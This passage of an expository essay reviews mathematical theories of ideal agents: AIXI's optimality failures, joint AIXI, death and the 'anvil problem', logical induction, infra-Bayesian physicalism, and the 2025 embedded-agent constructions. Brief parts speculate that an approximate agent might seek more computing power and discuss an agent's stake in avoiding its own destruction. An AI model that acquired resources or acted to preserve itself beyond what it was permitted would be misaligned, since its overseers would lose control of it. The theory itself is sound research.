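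Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the choice of machine. They call AIXI a "relative theory of intelligence", but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. Their verdict carries some weight because Hutter invented AIXI.

### An agent that stops exploring

Hutter had once conjectured that AIXI meets a different standard. Let $V^*$ be the highest value that any policy could get from the present history onwards, and $V^\pi$ the value that the agent's own policy gets. The agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap disappears in every environment:

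$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_t-V^\pi_t\right]=0$$

The agent may keep making mistakes forever, but they must become rarer. The strong version requires the gap itself to shrink to zero.

*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved the conjecture. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains the main idea, which is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. AIXI's formula counts the value of information, which is why the two-button agent gains by trying A first. But the agent discounts distant rewards, and at some point the small chance of finding something better is no longer worth the reward it would give up by exploring. The result covers any agent of this type that starts from a fixed prior, so choosing a better universal machine would not help.

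Other agents have trouble with these standards too. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's worlds, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. An agent that meets the strong standard must eventually stop making long runs of "down". In a second world, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent can't tell the two worlds apart without trying such a run, so it never gets the larger reward. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable agent meets even the weak standard, because a world could run the agent's program and reward every action except the one it picks. For some ways of discounting, they construct an uncomputable agent that does meet the weak standard. It resembles AIXI with extra exploration.

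*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later presented Inq, an agent with a bounded horizon that meets the strong standard with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not rule out Inq, because the proof applies to agents whose history determines their next action, and Inq explores partly at random.

It is doubtful that AIXI should meet either standard. An agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal from then on, because no action available there would earn more reward. Leike and Hutter note that one weakly optimal agent has to take exploratory actions even when it expects them to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. An agent that must try everything will eventually try something that destroys it, such as dropping an anvil on itself. AIXI's limited exploration may therefore be partly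 an advantage in a machine that can break.

### What is left of the praise

Besides getting the top score on its own machine, AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict correctly how much reward its own behaviour will bring, though not how much it would get by behaving differently. A similar agent does become strongly optimal if every world it considers possible is one where it can always recover from a mistake, and if it looks further and further ahead as it ages.

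Soares's statement that AIXI solves Hutter's problem is therefore true as he defined the problem, because he fixed a universal machine and asked only for a high score. But he also called the remaining difficulties minor and said that if real agents faced this problem, general intelligence would be a matter of approximating AIXI. That was too strong, because someone who took this advice with an unlucky choice of machine would be approximating an agent that obeys a foolish rule forever. Soares's doubts about the prior concerned a universe that no program can compute, whereas the punishing prior causes failures in ordinary computable worlds. Demski and Garrabrant's position was easier to defend, since they relied on AIXI's high average reward under its own weights and on a version that explores by Thompson sampling.

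### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The complaint also needed proof. The obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to let its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They found that people usually assumed this approach would fail, but that nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

Each of its hypotheses generates the whole history, actions included, without taking any input. Let $h$ be the history so far, and let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that the weighted mixture of hypotheses gives to a history that begins with $x$. To evaluate an action $a$, joint AIXI adds it to the history and works out the probability of each percept $e$:

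$$\xi(e\mid h\,a)=\frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

Suppose two hypotheses have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the first gives the agent a 10% chance of pressing B and the second a 90% chance. Ordinary AIXI keeps these weights when it considers pressing B, but joint AIXI changes them to 0.08 and 0.18, or about 31% and 69% of the total. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own choice as evidence about which world it is in, as evidential decision theory recommends.

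Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that none of its hypotheses can perform, so none of those hypotheses generates its history. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything about the actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Their test world returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the percept will match. The probability it gives the whole run of matching percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI always gives that run at least a fixed positive probability, because its list of possible worlds includes the copying world, which takes the actions as input.

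Wyeth and Hutter took this from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). In that paper, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it, a pattern they remark any child would quickly learn. Solomonoff induction can fail to learn it because some programs stop printing, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1.

To make the missing share large, Lattimore and colleagues pick a number $n$ and build a string bit by bit while a computer adds up the weights of the programs. Whenever the weight of the programs that continue the string with a particular bit passes $2^{-n}$, they add the opposite bit. Each step discards at least $2^{-n}$ of the weight, so the string stops growing after finitely many steps. The programs that go on to print another bit then have a combined weight of at most $2 \cdot 2^{-n}$. But $n$ is enough to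 reconstruct the string, so the string has a short description, and the programs that print it have a far larger combined weight. Nearly all of that weight must therefore belong to programs that print nothing after the string. Joining such strings for larger and larger $n$, and then doubling every bit, gives the sequence that defeats the predictor.

In the long run, the predictor gives almost no probability to the wrong bit. The missing probability goes to getting no bit at all. Dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum, which is called normalization, fixes this. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor learns any computable pattern of this type, however erratic the other bits are. This means that the repair people expected to fail partly works. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalized joint AIXI learns to predict the percepts of every deterministic environment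 on AIXI's list, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends.

The positive result covers predictions about the actions the agent takes, but doesn't show that the agent chooses good ones. Whether the result extends to random environments is an open problem. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) points out that the 2011 proof depends on an unpublished lemma, and gives its own proof for patterns that a program can check. Learning may also be slow. The same paper shows that the normalized predictor's total error on repeated bits can be infinite, even though the error on each bit approaches zero. A mixture like ordinary AIXI's, which takes the other bits as input, keeps the total below a limit that grows with the length of the pattern's program.

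Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't discuss joint AIXI, but their result suggests a problem for it. A predictor with infinite total error can grow more confident that the next bit will match, yet give probability zero to the pattern lasting forever. This could mislead an agent that plans far ahead. The sequences that cause this are uncomputable, though, and a computable random process has zero probability of producing one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also suspect that the failure without normalization occurs only for some of the equally universal choices of weights.

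The negative results all depend on the adversary. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that they meant joint AIXI as an illustration of failures, not as a proposed solution. Joint AIXI also does not help with Soares's games, because on Rob's computer it would still control only the output register.

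### Would AIXI drop an anvil on its head?

*The Problem with AIXI* blames the anvil problem partly on AIXI's belief that its experience will never end, but under some of AIXI's hypotheses, its experience does end. The probabilities these hypotheses assign to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that no further percept arrives, and prove that AIXI treats this outcome exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0.

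This makes its behaviour depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either die or live on with a reward of 0.3 per turn. It chooses to live. If the programmers subtract 1 from every reward, living gives a reward of −0.7 per turn while death still counts as 0, so the agent chooses death. Subtracting a constant would not change the behaviour of an agent whose probabilities add up to 1.

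Bensinger's charge was still partly right. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path approaches zero, however great the true danger is, because each turn it survives lowers the weight it gives to hypotheses that predicted its death. But it may continue to expect death from actions it avoids.

None of this settles whether AIXI would learn that an anvil is dangerous to its hardware. Hutter always insisted to Wyeth that it would avoid the anvil, since people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly did fine. Readers objected that people also feel pain, and that people who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth replied that engineers could give AIXI a similar signal through its rewards, and would have to protect it until it had learned enough.

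Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they noticed that they were using different definitions. AIXI's formula determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after an action it would not have chosen, such as one caused by an electrode someone has put in its circuits.

Suppose AIXI chooses button A, but the electrode makes its arm press B, which gives no reward. On the most direct definition, AIXI accepts the record that it pressed B and plans from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game. Similarly, AIXI learns that B gives no reward but nothing about electrodes. It has no reason to think that damage to its circuits would matter, so it might well drop the anvil.

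On the other definition, AIXI ignores the record of its actions. It uses its past percepts to work out what it would have chosen on each turn, and treats those choices as its actions. If its camera shows the arm pressing B, it learns that choosing A while the electrode is on makes the arm press B. A world with such an electrode is a computable environment, so AIXI can learn about it like any other.

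Wyeth proved an exact version of this. Let $f$ be a computable rule by which someone overrides the agent's actions, $\mu$ the world, and $\mu_f$ the same world with the overriding built into it. The agent that recomputes its choices, while suffering the interference, gets the same value in $\mu$ as an undisturbed AIXI gets in $\mu_f$:

$$V_\mu(\text{recomputing AIXI, overridden by } f)=V_{\mu_f}(\text{AIXI})$$

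Wyeth then argues informally that engineers could tamper harmlessly with AIXI's circuits while it watched. AIXI would learn how physical interference changes its actions and infer that a falling anvil would change them permanently and might end its rewards forever. It would learn that its body can stop carrying out its choices, but it would never believe that the choices themselves depend on its circuits.

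This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI's dualism must lead it to destroy itself. But the step from harmless tampering to the anvil is unproven, and the theorem assumes that the agent always works out its ideal choices correctly. A real machine would only approximate them. Wyeth saw that such a machine might mistake its earlier, cruder choices for interference and seek more computing power to reduce that interference, but could not prove this would happen. The theorem also covers only interference with actions, not a world that responds to how hot the agent gets while choosing.

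### Which claims have proofs?

| Informal claim | What the theorems establish |
| --- | --- |
| AIXI solves Hutter's problem | True for the Legg-Hutter measure that uses AIXI's own universal machine |
| For an agent outside its world, general intelligence comes down to approximating AIXI | Too strong, because some universal machines make AIXI nearly as bad as possible |
| The Legg-Hutter measure leaves out worlds that respond to how an agent computes | True by Soares's short argument of 2015, which none of the later results affect |
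| AIXI fails if its hypotheses also predict its actions | True without normalization if an adversary picks the actions. False for predictions in deterministic worlds with normalization. Unknown when the agent picks its own actions |
| AIXI cannot expect its own end | Too strong, though its estimate of the danger on its actual path falls towards zero |
| AIXI would drop an anvil on its head | Unproved, and dependent on how the definition treats overridden actions |

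The critics therefore gave AIXI too much credit as an agent outside its world, and assumed too quickly that every simple way of moving it inside would fail. Bad priors also affect what AIXI does with the anvil. "Drop the anvil on turn ten" and "never touch the anvil" are both computable rules, and for each one, Leike and Hutter's construction gives a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it for as many turns as anyone likes. Even with a settled definition for overridden actions, nobody can say what AIXI would do with the anvil until someone chooses the machine.

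## How much of an embedded counterpart to AIXI has been found?

Theorems show fairly exactly where AIXI and joint AIXI fail, but the critics had asked for a theory of agents inside their world as exact as Hutter's formula. Four proposals come closest. MIRI researchers produced logical induction, which replaces Solomonoff's method of prediction. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel replaced both AIXI's hypotheses and its way of scoring agents. Two constructions from 2025 keep most of AIXI but have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else.

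### A market in mathematical claims

Soares had argued that an agent inside its world must reason about computations that it can't run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), which he co-wrote, offered a partial solution.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30% that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly derives consequences of some axioms and publishes them.

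A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. The value of its shares depends on which sentences are true, which is often not yet known. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value its shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the published theorems still allow. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

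The criterion is a weaker form of an old argument for the laws of probability. Someone whose probabilities break those laws will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Logical inductors have to withstand only the bets that an efficient program can find.

Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes far too long to check. If shares in the three possible outputs for an input cost 30 cents each, a trader can buy one of each for 90 cents, and exactly one will pay $1. The trader can repeat this for one input after another, earning 10 cents each time without knowing anything else about the program. A logical inductor's prices for the three outputs must therefore approach a total of $1. Similarly, if a share in "this distant digit of π is a 7" costs 5 cents and no efficient method can predict such digits, a trader who keeps buying such shares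 earns an average of 5 cents on each, so the price must approach 10 cents.

The market doesn't need a trader that describes the whole world, because a trader can trade on one small fact about one pattern, whereas a program on Solomonoff's list has to predict every observation. The market can also assign sensible probabilities to claims about a computation too long for it to run, and a world that contains the market is such a computation.

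The market also prices sentences about its own prices, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a balancing price always exists. Reflective oracles avoid the same kind of contradiction by answering at random.

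### Better than Solomonoff in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues say that the right comparison for their algorithm is Solomonoff's theory, not a practical method. To compare the two, they add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ that the axioms never mention. The price of a claim about the first $n$ symbols is then a probability for a string of $n$ bits. Let $P_\infty$ be the price that the market approaches over unlimited time, and $M$ the probability that Solomonoff's weights give to the same string. They prove that there is a positive constant $C$ such that, for every string $\sigma$,

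$$P_\infty(\sigma) > C\cdot M(\sigma)$$

If $C$ were 1/1000, the market's total logarithmic loss would never exceed Solomonoff's by more than about 10 bits, however long the sequence.

$M$ does not dominate $P_\infty$, because for any constant there is a string whose probability under $P_\infty$ is more than that constant times its probability under $M$. $P_\infty$ assigns a fixed positive probability to the axioms of arithmetic all being true. $M$ can't, since a randomized algorithm could then produce a complete, consistent extension of arithmetic with positive probability, which is impossible.

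A simple trading strategy shows why the market's price for any single sentence that the axioms leave open never falls to zero. The trader starts with $1, spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, spends 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for $1 in total. The axioms can't disprove the sentence, so those shares could still pay out, and the trader's possible gains would be unlimited.

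These strong results concern the inductor's behavior in the limit. Its prices on any given day are computable, unlike Solomonoff's predictions, but no algorithm can calculate how long they will take to approach their final values. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal".

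### Why good beliefs do not yield a choice

Logical induction replaces only the predictive part of AIXI. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm can't even choose which sentences to spend more computation on, and they propose no rule for choosing actions. An obvious rule would be to use the inductor to estimate the reward from each action and take the action with the highest estimate.

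This rule can give a wrong probability in the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The probability of ending up with $5 after taking the $5 is the price of "I take the $5 and end up with $5" divided by the price of "I take the $5". Suppose that the agent will take the $10, and that these prices are 0.01 cents and 0.1 cents. Both are very close to zero, as they should be, so a trader has little to gain by correcting them. But dividing them gives a probability of 10%, when it should be 100%.

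An inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works can do even worse. In one of the paper's examples, "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 while "B" costs 1 cent, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such figures at 100%.

They list this among their open problems, with an example from mathematics. In 1993, a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has a proof, its falsehood would imply everything in standard logic, including that 1 = 2. An inductor may have had reasonable beliefs about what would follow before the proof arrived, but no theorem guarantees this. Agents face the same difficulty whenever they consider an action that they can prove they won't take. Logical induction therefore gives Emmy something like Alexei's ability to predict, but not a way to work out what would happen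 if she chose differently.

### Kosoy's list of defects

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and it takes AIXI as its starting point. It sets out to remove these defects:

- AIXI needs unlimited computing power.
- It does well on average over its own prior, but has no guarantee of doing well in any particular world.
- Its goal can refer only to what it observes.
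- Its hypotheses describe the world from the agent's own viewpoint, as if that viewpoint were special.
- The theory defines an ideal agent, but gives no good way to recognise a real one or work out what it wants.

Several of these match the critics' complaints. Maximizing expected utility is not on the list, because Kosoy thinks the many theories built on it justify keeping it.

The guarantee is missing partly because no agent could do well in every world, since an action that ruins the agent in one world may be the only safe one in another. Excluding such traps is not enough, because a world can be simple to describe and still take a long time to learn. If a world gives no reward until the agent enters a 20-bit password, the password adds only about 20 bits to the world's description, but the agent will need around half a million tries on average to find it. A useful guarantee would have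 to distinguish laws that an agent can learn from secrets that it can only guess.

Kosoy and Appel's main tool is infra-Bayesianism. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by the worst result that any distribution in the set allows. A hypothesis can therefore specify that every second bit is 0 and leave the other bits open. It can be true even when the world is too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe in full. Reflective oracles solve a similar problem by including the agent itself among the hypotheses, whereas infra-Bayesianism only requires at least one hypothesis to be true and useful.

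### Which programs is the universe running?

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) applies this idea to naturalized induction. It begins with a problem caused by AIXI's viewpoint. An AIXI that learns physics also needs a rule that picks out its camera's pixels from the rest of the universe. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black, which is a very simple event from AIXI's viewpoint. A program which adds that the laws of physics change once the screen goes black might be only 10 bits longer than the true one. It would have about a thousandth of the true program's weight, and nothing AIXI saw before the towel would be evidence against it. A physicist would find it absurd to worry that covering a camera might change the laws of physics.

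AIXI also can't reason about where it came from. None of its hypotheses describes a world that produces the agent, so AIXI gives a theory such as evolution no extra weight for explaining why the agent exists.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about what every program outputs and what state the physical world is in. It contains no actions or percepts. The states may be arrangements of atoms in one hypothesis and of quantum fields in another. The agent's own source code is among the programs, so its behaviour is another mathematical fact it is uncertain about.

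An operation called the bridge transform then works out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The lamp could be on regardless of the output 20% of the time and off regardless 10% of the time. In the remaining 70% of cases, its state must depend on the output. The bridge transform therefore gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the universe runs the program. It never gives an upper limit, because a closer look might reveal a smaller feature of the world that also depends on the program.

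This requires the agent to be uncertain about the program's output in the infra-Bayesian sense, meaning that it considers several outputs possible without assigning them probabilities. Kosoy explained to a reader that with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that the universe runs more or less every program.

### Scoring an agent by its source code

Kosoy and Appel's scores depend on which computations the universe runs and what those computations output, not on a reward signal. For a selfish agent, the relevant computations are runs of its own program on the histories it might experience. For an agent that wants diamond, they are simulations of the physics that defines diamond. This gives an answer to Soares's question of how a goal can refer to something that causes the agent's percepts, although somebody still has to write the simulation. Kosoy and Appel work through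 a smaller case, in which the agent wants certain patterns in the Game of Life.

A policy's score is the worst expected loss that the hypotheses allow if the agent's program follows that policy on every real history. A history is real if the universe ran the agent's program at each earlier step. Without this condition, the score would also depend on what copies of the agent do when someone starts them up with false memories, and the agent could never learn to trust its own memories.

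They then score the agent itself, by comparing the policy that its source code produces with policies drawn at random:

$$g=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\text{loss}(\pi)\le \text{loss}(\text{the agent's own policy})\big]$$

If one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 10. This measure scores an agent's source code, whereas the Legg-Hutter measure scores a function from histories to actions.

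The new measure has no obvious top-scoring agent to serve as a counterpart to AIXI. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it has no source code to score. Other definitions of a perfect agent are circular, because the best policy depends on the agent's code, and Kosoy and Appel don't know whether any agent satisfies such a definition. They expect to be able to prove that agents with arbitrarily high scores exist. Such an agent would read its own code and search by brute force for a policy very close to the best.

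The theory also restricts which preferences an agent can have. The bridge transform can never establish that the universe is *not* running a program, so an agent can't prefer that the universe run fewer programs. In Kosoy's example, the only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green one. An agent must rank a universe with both at least as high as one with only the red room, even if it hates green. A universe with neither ranks lowest. One reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than the destruction of the universe.

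Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and, about a year after publishing the theory, still knew of no solution that didn't require accepting something strange. Kosoy has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory. Most of what the two authors proved concerns the bridge transform on finite sets. They had not shown that physicalist agents learn faster or more reliably than AIXI, though better learning was part of the reason for wanting such agents.

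### An AIXI that may not trust itself

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, stays much closer to Hutter's formula. Wyeth returned to the idea behind joint AIXI, whose hypotheses generate actions as well as percepts, and let those hypotheses consult a reflective oracle. The agent's own behaviour is then on its list, and nobody has to assume that an adversary picks its actions. If $h$ is the history so far, $\xi$ the weighted mixture of hypotheses, and the factors $\gamma$ discount later rewards, the agent's choice on turn $k$ is

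$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\gamma_k r_k+\gamma_{k+1}r_{k+1}+\cdots \,\big|\, h\,a\big]$$

This formula has only one maximum, while AIXI's has one for every remaining turn. The agent chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones from experience.

Wyeth illustrates the advantage with a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn that it misbehaves there and take this into account before it goes in.

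An example that Wyeth credits to Appel shows the disadvantage. An agent on an island wants to reach a better one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.6, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump in and then swim, so it expects a value of 1. Wyeth's agent has to predict what it will do in the water. If it thinks it is equally likely to swim or sink, it values jumping at only 0.5, so it stays and never learns which it would have done.

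Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust removes this problem. According to the theorem, an agent in a deterministic world would do almost as well as the best possible policy if it were nearly certain that its percepts come from that world and its actions from its own policy. Wyeth later added a note calling the theorem "currently broken", because the agent may underestimate actions that its policy never takes.

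The swimmer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own policy, and that its policy is to stay. When it considers jumping, it has to condition on an action its policy never takes. This rules out the hypothesis it was 99% sure of, so what it expects in the water depends entirely on the hypotheses that make up the other 1%. If they predict that it will sink, it stays, in line with its policy. Wyeth thinks a special choice of oracle might make the result hold, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

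This is close to the five-and-ten problem. Wyeth's agent never has to divide zero by zero, because its prior gives every finite history some probability. But an agent that has read its own source code may give some actions a probability extremely close to zero, and Wyeth leaves open what then happens to its estimates.

Wyeth has a more encouraging result about the boundary between agent and world. He compares an agent that starts with a single joint belief about its policy and its environment to one that starts with a separate belief about each. With a reflective oracle, the joint belief and the combined separate beliefs each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The agent with separate beliefs can therefore learn that it is part of the world, and the agent with a joint belief can learn that the boundary holds. Nobody has proved this for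 AIXI without an oracle, and a related result for joint AIXI suggests the opposite.

Wyeth finds Soares's overheating agent less convincing, arguing that an approximation of AIXI that controls what its hardware computes would learn what makes it hot, and that one without that control faces "kind of" an unfair problem. This is a fair defense of AIXI as a design, but it doesn't address Soares's point in 2015 that the Legg-Hutter measure leaves such worlds out.

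More importantly, Wyeth concedes to MIRI that AIXI's theory can't directly deal with limits on computing power. An agent with AIXI's resources has no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so studying it reveals little about agents that need them. Wyeth also thinks that MIRI set a very high bar, since a complete theory of embedded agents would almost be a design for superintelligence. Wyeth instead asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act, which is meant to be an easier question. But every agent inside a computationally bounded universe is itself bounded, and Wyeth admits that the answer might be a "theory of nothing".

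### Agents that reason from their likeness to others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and a team at Google that includes Hutter, develops self-prediction for worlds with many agents. It calls each hypothesis a universe, which combines the agent's policy with its environment. An agent learns which universe it is in by observing its own actions and what happens around it.

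The agent's actions are then evidence about others. In the prisoner's dilemma, say each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own always does better by defecting. But suppose the agent believes its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$. Cooperating then has expected value $2q$, and defecting has expected value $q+3(1-q) = 3-2q$. Cooperating is better whenever $q$ is above 3/4, as it is against an exact copy, where $q$ is 1.

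Simplicity weights lead agents towards beliefs of this kind without anyone adding them. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000. Describing the same agent twice takes little more than 1,000, so a universe with two copies starts with far more weight than one with two unrelated agents. The paper proves that under a prior like Solomonoff's, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents.

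The Nash equilibrium of classical game theory leaves out links of this kind between players, so Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for their agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to everyone else's. They prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to playing such an equilibrium if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses. They use reflective oracles to meet this condition for a list of hypotheses that includes every computable universe.

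Because the equilibrium is subjective, an agent can be in it while holding a false belief about an action it never tries, as the two stubborn players of Matching Pennies did. The paper also defines an objective version that uses the true similarities between agents, but the convergence theorem is about the subjective one. Whether cooperating with a copy is rational remains a dispute between evidential decision theory, which the paper defends, and causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes.

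Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents could set a "gold standard" for embedded learning among many agents, much as AIXI did for a single agent outside its world. They also see their agents as a model of current AI systems, which often use one network to predict both actions and percepts.

### How close are the candidates?

Soares had wanted a set of worlds, a score and a set of weights. The four proposals fill those places as follows.

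| | Hypotheses | Score | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical induction | Traders, none of which has to describe a whole world | Whether an efficient trader can exploit the prices | Simpler claims keep a higher minimum probability |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Joint beliefs about program outputs and physical states | How few random policies do as well as the agent | Simplicity, with the exact prior undecided |
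| Wyeth's agent | Oracle programs that generate actions and percepts | Expected discounted reward | Simplicity |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | Universes that include the agent's policy | Expected reward, treating the agent's own action as evidence | Simplicity |

Kosoy and Appel come closest to the problem Soares posed, because only they drop fixed channels from their hypotheses and reward as the goal. But they define no ideal agent and offer little proof that their agents learn. The two constructions from 2025 define ideal agents, with formulas that resemble Hutter's. Those agents still choose from a fixed set of actions, so neither could save the prizes in Soares's box by deciding to think less. Both also need an oracle that nobody can build. Wyeth and Hutter had already named unlimited computation as the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and said that it leaves unclear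 how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Logical induction is the only one of the four with a working algorithm for a reasoner with limited computing power, but it includes no method for choosing actions.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

*Logical Induction*, which Soares co-wrote in 2016, describes itself as a first step towards models of agents that reason about themselves with limited time. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It reported in its newsletter that June that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, was leaving to work independently. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had backed the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. The reason they gave for turning away from this research was the speed of AI progress, not that its questions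 were the wrong ones. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

Some of the work has continued elsewhere. Wyeth wrote in 2025 that Demski and collaborators were studying "tiling" for agents with limited computing power. Tiling concerns the conditions under which an agent approves of successors that reason as it does. Fallenstein and Soares studied the same problem in 2014 with their agent that never presses the button.

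Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes a two-person group, Kosoy and Appel, that spent about $400,000 in a year. MIRI helped fund it through a grant to Kosoy personally. The group now focuses on how learners can exploit worlds built from simpler parts, agents that reason about their own computations, and worlds with several agents. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised none.

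An announcement on Dellago's LessWrong page introduces AIXI Labs, an organisation that plans to use AIXI and the mathematics behind it to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence could threaten humanity's survival. It also plans to develop safeguards. The page also has a call for applications to Agent Foundations 2026, a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University with room for about 35 people.
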